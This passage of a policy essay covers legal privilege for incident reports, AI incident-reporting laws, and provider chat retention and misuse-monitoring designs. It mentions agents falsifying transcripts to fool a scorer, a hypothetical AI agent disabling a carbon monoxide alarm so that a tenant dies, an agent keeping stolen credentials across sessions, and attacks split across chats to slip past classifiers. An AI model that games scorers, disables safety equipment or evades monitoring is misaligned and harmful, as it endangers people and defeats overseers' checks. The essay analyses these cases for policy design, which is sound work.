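### Where the hospital privilege ends

Whether a document is privileged often depends on why somebody wrote it. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), HHS's guidance on the Act, gives the example of a list of the staff present at an incident. The list is not privileged if the hospital made it for routine scheduling, but it could be if the hospital made it only for a patient safety organisation.

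HHS had noticed two apparent abuses. Some hospitals kept records required by regulators only in the protected system, and then refused to disclose them. Others made a required record, put a copy in the protected system, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS responded that a legally required record is never privileged, and that if the original disappears while the hospital still has to keep it, the protected copy loses its privilege. This partly reversed HHS's earlier position.

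Disputes over the same boundary have also reached state courts. In Tibbs v. Bunnell (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that an incident report was not privileged because state rules required hospitals to make such reports. Two years later, in Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse, it let hospitals use the protected system more freely, as long as they met their state duties. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of "adverse medical incidents", and in Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital (2017) the state's highest court held that the federal Act did not override that right.

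Pennsylvania courts have applied the Act unevenly, according to Faben (2024), a lawyer who defends health care facilities. He calls the result an uncertain privilege that is "little better than no privilege at all". He has a professional interest in a stronger privilege, but his practical point is sound, because a nurse has to decide how frankly to write a report before an appeals court rules on whether it is privileged.

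### Do protected reports make anyone safer?

There is some evidence that protection brings in more reports, but little that it prevents accidents.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, made the reports confidential, and exempted honest mistakes from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and because the duty to report and the protections began together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

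NASA's system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*. The total shows that aviation workers trust the system or value the immunity, probably both. Because people choose what to report, the total doesn't measure how often mistakes happen. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, radar and training have also improved, so the share of the improvement due to reporting is unknown.

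The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In 2012 the HHS inspector general checked whether hospitals' incident systems had recorded cases of harm that a review of medical records had found among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The systems had captured about 14% of them. In roughly six out of ten cases, staff had not thought the event was something to report, and a privilege can't do much about that. The study doesn't test the 2005 Act itself, however, because the Act's detailed rules took effect only in January 2009.

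In a 2019 survey by the same office, 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those thought its feedback had helped prevent future harm. The second figure reflects hospitals' opinions of a service they had chosen, and the survey did not measure injuries.

### What injured people lose

The main objection to these protections is that they take evidence away from the people who most need it. A hospital's analysis may be the only document that connects an overdose to a decision about how to store drug vials. Without it, the patient has to pay an expert to trace that connection again, and the expert can't interview the staff as freely as the hospital did.

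Supporters reply that the underlying facts remain available. HHS quotes Senator Mike Enzi, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, as saying that what plaintiffs' lawyers could already get "will remain available just as it is today". Witnesses can still testify about what they saw, even if their written accounts are privileged. HHS's rule in the Federal Register (2008) makes a more qualified claim, that the original records remain available "in most instances" for meeting other reporting duties.

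The reply works well when the original records are detailed, but less well when the facts depend on witnesses' memories. A chart shows the drug, the dose and the time, and any doctor can read it. A nurse who writes a full account for the patient safety organisation on the night of the overdose may remember much less when a lawyer questions her two years later. Privileged analysis is therefore easiest to justify where another law already requires a good factual record.

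### Reporting rules for AI incidents

California and New York require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents", such as a death or serious damage to property. The table draws on the text of the state laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and on Article 73 of the AI Act.

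| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 15 days after learning of the incident |
| Shorter deadlines | 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours for imminent danger of death or serious injury | 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
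| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Rule against use in a lawsuit | None | None | None |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

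The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the start of incident reporting under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes guidance written for that date. But the digital omnibus has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, so few companies will have a system that clearly falls under Article 73 before then. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

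The exemptions in California and New York only stop people, such as journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers, from getting a report from the state through a public records request. A plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy in discovery, and the hearsay rule wouldn't keep it out because it is the company's own statement. Both laws preserve existing rights and remedies. New York's does not let private individuals sue over a breach of the Act, but that doesn't prevent them from using a report as evidence in an ordinary negligence suit.

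The EU's new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, including software and AI. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence to a plaintiff and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

States can use the reports too. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI, may pass incident reports to other agencies. The FAA abandoned a similar arrangement in 1975, when it decided that the body with the power to punish pilots should not receive their reports.

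Failing to report is itself a violation, but the required report is short. California's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A cautious lawyer could satisfy these requirements in a paragraph without explaining why the incident occurred.

The state laws also leave out most near misses. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face might fit, because the agents falsified parts of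 their transcripts to fool a scorer. But OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test did not show a greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

### A disabled alarm

A hypothetical accident illustrates how stronger protection might work. A California landlord uses an AI agent to run the boilers in its apartment buildings. One January night, a carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting down a boiler. The agent classifies the alarm as faulty and disables it, and a tenant dies. Two weeks earlier, an engineer at the company that developed the agent had seen the agent mute a sensor in another building, where nobody was hurt.

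The developer might not have to report even the death. California's law doesn't define loss of control, and the company could argue that the agent had permission to change alarm settings and used it badly. The law almost certainly wouldn't require a report about the muted sensor, although one might have saved the tenant.

Suppose the state creates an independent board for AI accidents, with rules borrowed from aviation and hospitals. The table shows how those rules might apply to each record when the tenant's family sues.

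| Record | Available to the family? | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions, tool calls and results | Yes | Flight data, medical chart |
| Agent's reasoning text | Yes, with limits on who may read it | Medical chart, with a protective order |
| Automatic safety flag on the muted sensor | Yes | Original hospital record |
| Engineer's report to the board about the sensor | No, except in a criminal case after a judge's private review | Hospital analysis |
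| Board's interviews with engineers after the death | No, but the family can question the engineers under oath | Witness account written for a patient safety organisation |
| Developer's analysis of the cause, written for the board | No | Hospital analysis |
| Board's finding on the cause | The family can read it but not use it at trial | NTSB accident report |

The hardest choice is whether to shield the agent's reasoning text, which, like a cockpit conversation, may explain why the alarm was disabled. The cockpit rules protect people who would otherwise object to being recorded. An agent doesn't object, and its reasoning is part of the original record. If the family couldn't see it, they might lose their only evidence that the agent noticed the gas reading and ignored it. Developers might record less reasoning if it could be used in lawsuits, so the law would also have to require them to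 keep it for agents that control safety equipment.

The engineer's report is the family's biggest loss because it could prove the company knew about the danger. The family could still get the agent's log from the other building and the automatic flag, if they knew to ask for them. The board could solve this by requiring a brief factual record of the date, the building and what the agent did for every near miss, kept outside the protected system. The engineer's opinion about why a near miss happened and whether her managers had been careless would stay protected.

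Any doctor can read a patient's medical chart, but only the developer can rerun the agent, and it may have retired that version of the model by the time of the trial. A developer that wants to keep its own tests privileged should therefore have to preserve the model and let the family's expert test it.

Under the hospital law, the hospital decides what to put in the protected system and a judge settles disputes later, which is partly why there are so many disputes. The aviation rules are better here. The board would decide what to publish, and a judge could order more released after a private review if the family could not otherwise get a fair trial. The HHS rule on missing originals should also apply, so that the family could have the board's copy if the developer lost the agent's log. Unlike METR at OpenAI, the board would need the power to demand records and choose its own questions.

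NASA (2021) has promoted its reporting system as a model for other fields, but limited immunity would not help the engineer much. She has no licence to worry about, as a pilot does, and is more likely to worry about her job. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but one muted sensor probably doesn't count as either. The hospital law would suit her better because it protects any employee who in good faith reports a safety problem, however small.

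## Provider retention schedules and monitoring that stores less

An accident board, like a court, can study only the records that still exist when it asks for them. For most AI conversations, whether a record still exists depends on the provider's retention schedule, the published rules on how long it keeps each kind of data. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar rules for ordinary chats but very different ones for flagged chats.

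### How long each company keeps a chat

The table draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its published data rules for the API. The Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers consumers, and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, which covers businesses.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it |
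| Deleted consumer chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat used for training | No fixed period | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
| Flagged chat | No fixed limit if security requires keeping it | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifier's output | Up to 30 days for the API, with exceptions | Up to 7 years |
| Chat in a workplace product | Depends on the workspace's policy | Until someone deletes it, then up to 30 days |
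| API prompts and replies | Up to 30 days for most uses | Up to 30 days for most uses |

Anthropic and OpenAI both keep data longer when the law requires it. Anthropic's retention period for flagged chats is long, but users can look it up. OpenAI's security exception has no maximum retention period, so a user who deletes a flagged ChatGPT conversation can't tell when OpenAI will erase it.

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete files the user saved separately, which remain until the user deletes them too. OpenAI can also keep a chat that it had already de-identified and disconnected from the user's account. Temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

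*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) compared the main providers in autumn 2025, when Google's Gemini app kept chats for 18 months by default. If a human reviewer had read or annotated a chat, Google kept it for three years even if the user deleted it, and these were probably the chats that users would most like to erase.

Anthropic has shortened some retention periods and lengthened others. In 2024, it kept feedback and the data attached to it for ten years; it now keeps feedback for five. Its two-year rule for flagged chats applied only to consumer and trial services in 2024 but now covers business customers as well. In September 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Mireshghallah and Li reported that the retention period for those who didn't opt out rose from 30 days to five years.

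A classifier's score can outlast the chat it describes by five years. Suppose the bookkeeper's question about fake suppliers had scored 0.85 instead of 0.71, and her provider used Anthropic's schedule. In the third year, the provider could still have the score but not the text. A fraud victim might use the score to argue that the provider had been warned, and nobody could read the chat to confirm that the bookkeeper was planning a novel.

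### Two chats over two years

Suppose the bookkeeper has two chats on the same day, both covered by Anthropic's consumer retention schedule. One is about a recipe and the other is about the novel, which this time the classifier flags as a usage policy violation. She has turned off training on her chats, and she deletes both that evening.

| Time | Recipe chat | Flagged chat |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Gone from her history but still on the servers | Gone from her history; text and score on the servers |
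| Day 30 | Deleted from the servers | Text and score may remain |
| Month 6 | Nothing left | Text and score may remain |
| Year 2 | Nothing left | Text deleted; score may remain until year 7 |

If a litigation hold broad enough to cover both chats begins on day 20, the provider has to keep both until the hold ends, even if that takes four years. If the hold begins in month 3, only the flagged chat is left to preserve.

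By month 3, a litigant will therefore find that most of the deleted chats still stored are ones a classifier selected. These may be good evidence about one user, but they can't show how common a problem is, because the ordinary chats needed for comparison are gone. OpenAI could not have based an argument on 24 matches in 20 million conversations if it had kept only the conversations its software flagged as suspicious.

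According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the hold in the Times case covered consumers and small teams but not Enterprise or university customers. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their chats. When the order ended, OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

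Employers also have to plan for legal holds. OpenAI keeps the compliance logs it offers business customers for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. An employer that starts downloading only after a lawsuit begins will already have lost the logs older than 30 days.

### Zero data retention for the strongest models

Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review and report them.

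In 2026 Anthropic briefly stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that from 9 June the company would keep these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic also ruled out zero data retention in any workspace where people could use the models. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, and that banks, health care providers and law firms found they couldn't adopt them.

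Anthropic's reason for the retention rule was that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. Software that checks each request and then discards it will miss this. In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers would store the chats, and Anthropic's software would monitor them where they were stored. Eligible customers got zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, although in November Anthropic's page on the subject still listed limited retention as a requirement for its most capable models.

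OpenAI had announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a specific model after giving written notice. It can then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep the chats its classifiers flag and let staff read them.

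Anthropic seems to have changed course because of its customers' legal duties, not because of a lawsuit against it. Large companies had enough bargaining power to get a technical alternative. Consumers, whose chats made up the 20 million in the Times case, have not been offered one.

### Keeping only what a classifier flags

The simplest way to store less is to sort chats as they arrive:

1. A classifier scores the prompt and the reply.
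2. If the score is below a threshold, the provider deletes the text once it has answered.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the provider keeps the chat and the score for review.
4. The provider deletes the flagged chat when the review or a fixed period ends.

A hypothetical example illustrates the drawbacks of this. A chatbot handles 50 million chats in a month, 5,000 of them seriously harmful. The classifier misses 8% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones.

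| Outcome | Harmful chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and kept | 4,600 | About 50,000 |
| Deleted unseen | 400 | About 49.9 million |

The provider stores only about one chat in 900, which greatly improves privacy, but it deletes 400 harmful chats that nobody has read. Suppose its engineers build a classifier six weeks later that would have missed only 100 of the original 5,000 harmful chats. It could find at least 300 of the 400 deleted chats if the text still existed.

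The provider wouldn't know its miss rate either. A random 1% sample of the unflagged chats would contain about 500,000 chats, with only four expected to be harmful. The sample could easily contain anywhere from one to eight by chance, so the provider might estimate anywhere from 100 to 800 missed harmful chats.

Sampling chats that scored just below the threshold would work better. Suppose 200,000 chats scored between 0.60 and 0.80, including 300 of the 400 missed harmful chats. A sample of 20,000 from that range would contain about 30 harmful chats, enough for a usable estimate of the misses there. It would provide no information about the 100 harmful chats with lower scores.

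Innocent users can also lose evidence. If the provider keeps only the message that triggered the classifier, the bookkeeper's note about the novel is lost. Keeping the whole conversation whenever one message is flagged would fix this with little downside.

It would not help with a hacker who splits an attack into 20 innocent-looking questions and asks each in a separate chat. No chat would cross the threshold, so the provider would delete them all.

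### Monitoring chats that the customer stores

Anthropic's replacement for the 30-day rule is meant to catch the hacker with 20 questions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, described the public beta that began in November:

1. The customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Automated monitoring reads a rolling window of this traffic and looks for patterns across requests.
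3. When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies.
4. The customer's security staff retrieve the alert, look up the chats and decide what to do.

Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the chats. If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring. Pogorelec cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September as the kind of attack the system should detect. In that operation, which targeted about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

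OpenAI's version differs mainly in what the provider learns. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, and a customer who objects can share the chats in an appeal.

Either system should work well against an intruder who has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the intruder. If the customer's managers are committing fraud, Anthropic's alert goes to the organisation they control. OpenAI could suspend the account, but nobody outside the customer could read the chats to check whether the alert was right. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Microsoft likewise warns customers of its Azure OpenAI service that detection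 may be less accurate without human review.

Under this kind of zero data retention, a litigant has to look for the log somewhere other than the provider. The Stack notes that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. If the plumbing firm qualified for such an arrangement, the transcript of its agent's $4,800 payment would be in the firm's own cloud account. The bookkeeper would have to get it from the firm that was suing her, and she would have no provider's copy to compare it against.

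Customers also have to trust that the monitoring software does only what the provider has promised. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discussed confidential computing as a possible safeguard. The monitoring program runs in a protected part of a computer's memory that even the machine's operator can't read. Before releasing its key, the customer's system gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running there, and it withholds the key if the program isn't the approved one. Tetali listed software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems. Each update changes the program, so somebody has to approve the new version before the customer's key will work, even for an urgent repair.

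### Studying groups of chats

Some safety questions concern trends rather than individual users. Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, was designed to answer these without having analysts read conversations:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups the conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
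4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst might see what share of chats involved plotting crime novels, but not which users had those chats. Anthropic used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, whose individual chats looked harmless. The company later used it for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use AI at work. In 2025, Google researchers published Urania, a related system with a mathematical privacy guarantee. It adds random noise so that the results would be nearly the same with or without any one conversation.

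The privacy protection also limits what these systems can find. The minimum group size that keeps the bookkeeper anonymous would also hide a lone user planning an attack. Once the conversations are deleted, analysts can't ask new questions about them, such as whether the crime novelists wanted unusually practical details.

### Removing names from the text

De-identification keeps more of each chat. Software finds names, addresses and account numbers and replaces each with a label such as "Person 4". The provider separates the text from the user's account and either destroys or locks away the list linking labels to names. OpenAI has released a model for the detection step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reported that anyone can download and customise it.

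The provider has to choose how consistent the labels should be across chats. If "Person 4" is the same person in every chat, a safety team can follow a stalker's interest in one woman over several months. But a reader who collects enough facts about "Person 4" may work out who that person is. Using new labels in every chat makes identification harder, but it also hides the pattern of stalking.

Cutting the link between a chat and a user's account may also harm the user, because the provider may then be unable to find the chat when she wants it deleted or needs it to defend herself.

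### Keys that two parties must combine

A provider can also keep the full text but make it impossible for any one organisation to read. It encrypts the chats and divides the key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979:

1. Take the key, say the number 7, and pick a random number, say 5.
2. Draw the line y = 7 + 5x. The shares are the values of y when x is 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22.
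3. Give one share each to the provider, an outside auditor and a court-approved trustee, and erase the original key.
4. To open the chats, combine two shares. A line that passes through 12 at x = 1 and 22 at x = 3 has a slope of 5, so at x = 0 its value is 7, the key.

A single share is useless on its own because a line through one point can have any slope, so it can take any value at x = 0. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which this is strictly true.

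Splitting the decryption key among the provider, an auditor and a trustee, so that any two can open the chats together, prevents a curious employee from browsing them. It also stops the provider from making the chats unreadable by destroying its own share, because the auditor and the trustee can still open them. A customer who holds the only key could destroy the evidence by losing that key. When the retention period ends, any two of the three parties can make the text unreadable by deleting their shares. If a lawsuit begins before then, the legal hold must cover all three.

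The arrangement slows urgent work. A reviewer who sees signs of a planned shooting can't wait days for the trustee, so the provider would still need to classify chats before locking them. To recheck a month of chats with a better classifier, the provider would also have to open all of them, though the auditor could insist that only software read them.

### Logs that reveal alteration

The bookkeeper still needs a way to tell whether the firm has edited its copy of the agent transcript. A hash chain could provide one by linking the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each entry to the one before it.

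1. When the agent searches the mailbox, the logging system records the entry and calculates its hash.
2. When the search result arrives, the system calculates a hash from the new entry and the previous hash together.
3. It does the same for the payment and every later step, so each hash depends on everything before it.
4. Each evening it sends the latest hash to an outside organisation.
5. To check the log, an expert recalculates the whole chain and compares the last hash with the one the outside organisation holds.

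If the firm removed the forged email after that evening, every later hash would change, and the last one would no longer match the copy held by the outside organisation. The firm could recalculate the chain to hide the edit, but it couldn't change that copy. The outside organisation receives only a code, so it learns nothing about the firm's invoices.

Like a single fingerprint, a chain can't show that an entry was false from the start. It also can't show that the system failed to record an entry.

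A provider can delete a chat's text without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the chat's hash. If a message is short, though, somebody could guess the wording and test whether it produces the same hash. To prevent this, the system should add a long random number to each entry before calculating its hash, and delete that number along with the text.

### What a court, an investigator and a regulator would accept

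The ratings below are judgements about typical cases, since no court or privacy regulator seems to have ruled on most of these designs.

| Design | Court | Safety investigator | Privacy regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only flagged chats | Useful for flagged users, but no basis for comparison | Cannot measure misses or recheck old chats | Likely to approve if retention periods are short |
| Customer stores chats, software monitors them | Can order the customer to produce them | Needs the customer's cooperation | Likely to approve, but the customer must justify its own storage |
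| Aggregate analysis | Little use in an individual case | Good for trends, poor for a single incident | Likely to approve if groups are large |
| De-identified chats | Good for rates, poor for one person's intentions | Good for most research, poor for tracing an attacker | Depends on how easily someone could identify the users |
| Split-key storage | Full text, if the holders obey the court | Full text after a delay | May object to how much the provider stores |
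| Hash chain | Helps to authenticate a log | Reveals later changes | Little objection if the provider can erase the text |

Split-key storage serves courts and investigators best, and a provider could answer much of a regulator's objection by limiting the storage period. It could lock up every chat for 30 days, then delete all but the flagged chats and the sample from just below the threshold. For the invented chatbot, that would leave about 75,000 of 50 million chats. Engineers who improved the classifier in week three could recheck the whole month, and the sample would show roughly how many harmful chats the classifier had narrowly missed.

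European regulators would probably want a separate justification for each part, since the 30-day store is meant to detect misuse and the sample is meant to measure errors. A provider could honestly give both justifications.

A judge could issue another order like Wang's however the keys were arranged. If one came on day 29, the provider would have to keep 50 million chats that it had planned to delete the next day. The split key would still control who could open them, and the court could use the auditor and the trustee to enforce its own limits on access.

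Most of the remaining loss of privacy would fall on the users whose chats are sampled. The bookkeeper's chat scored 0.71, so it could easily be among the 20,000. The provider should remove her name but keep the whole conversation until it has measured the classifier's errors, then delete the conversation immediately.
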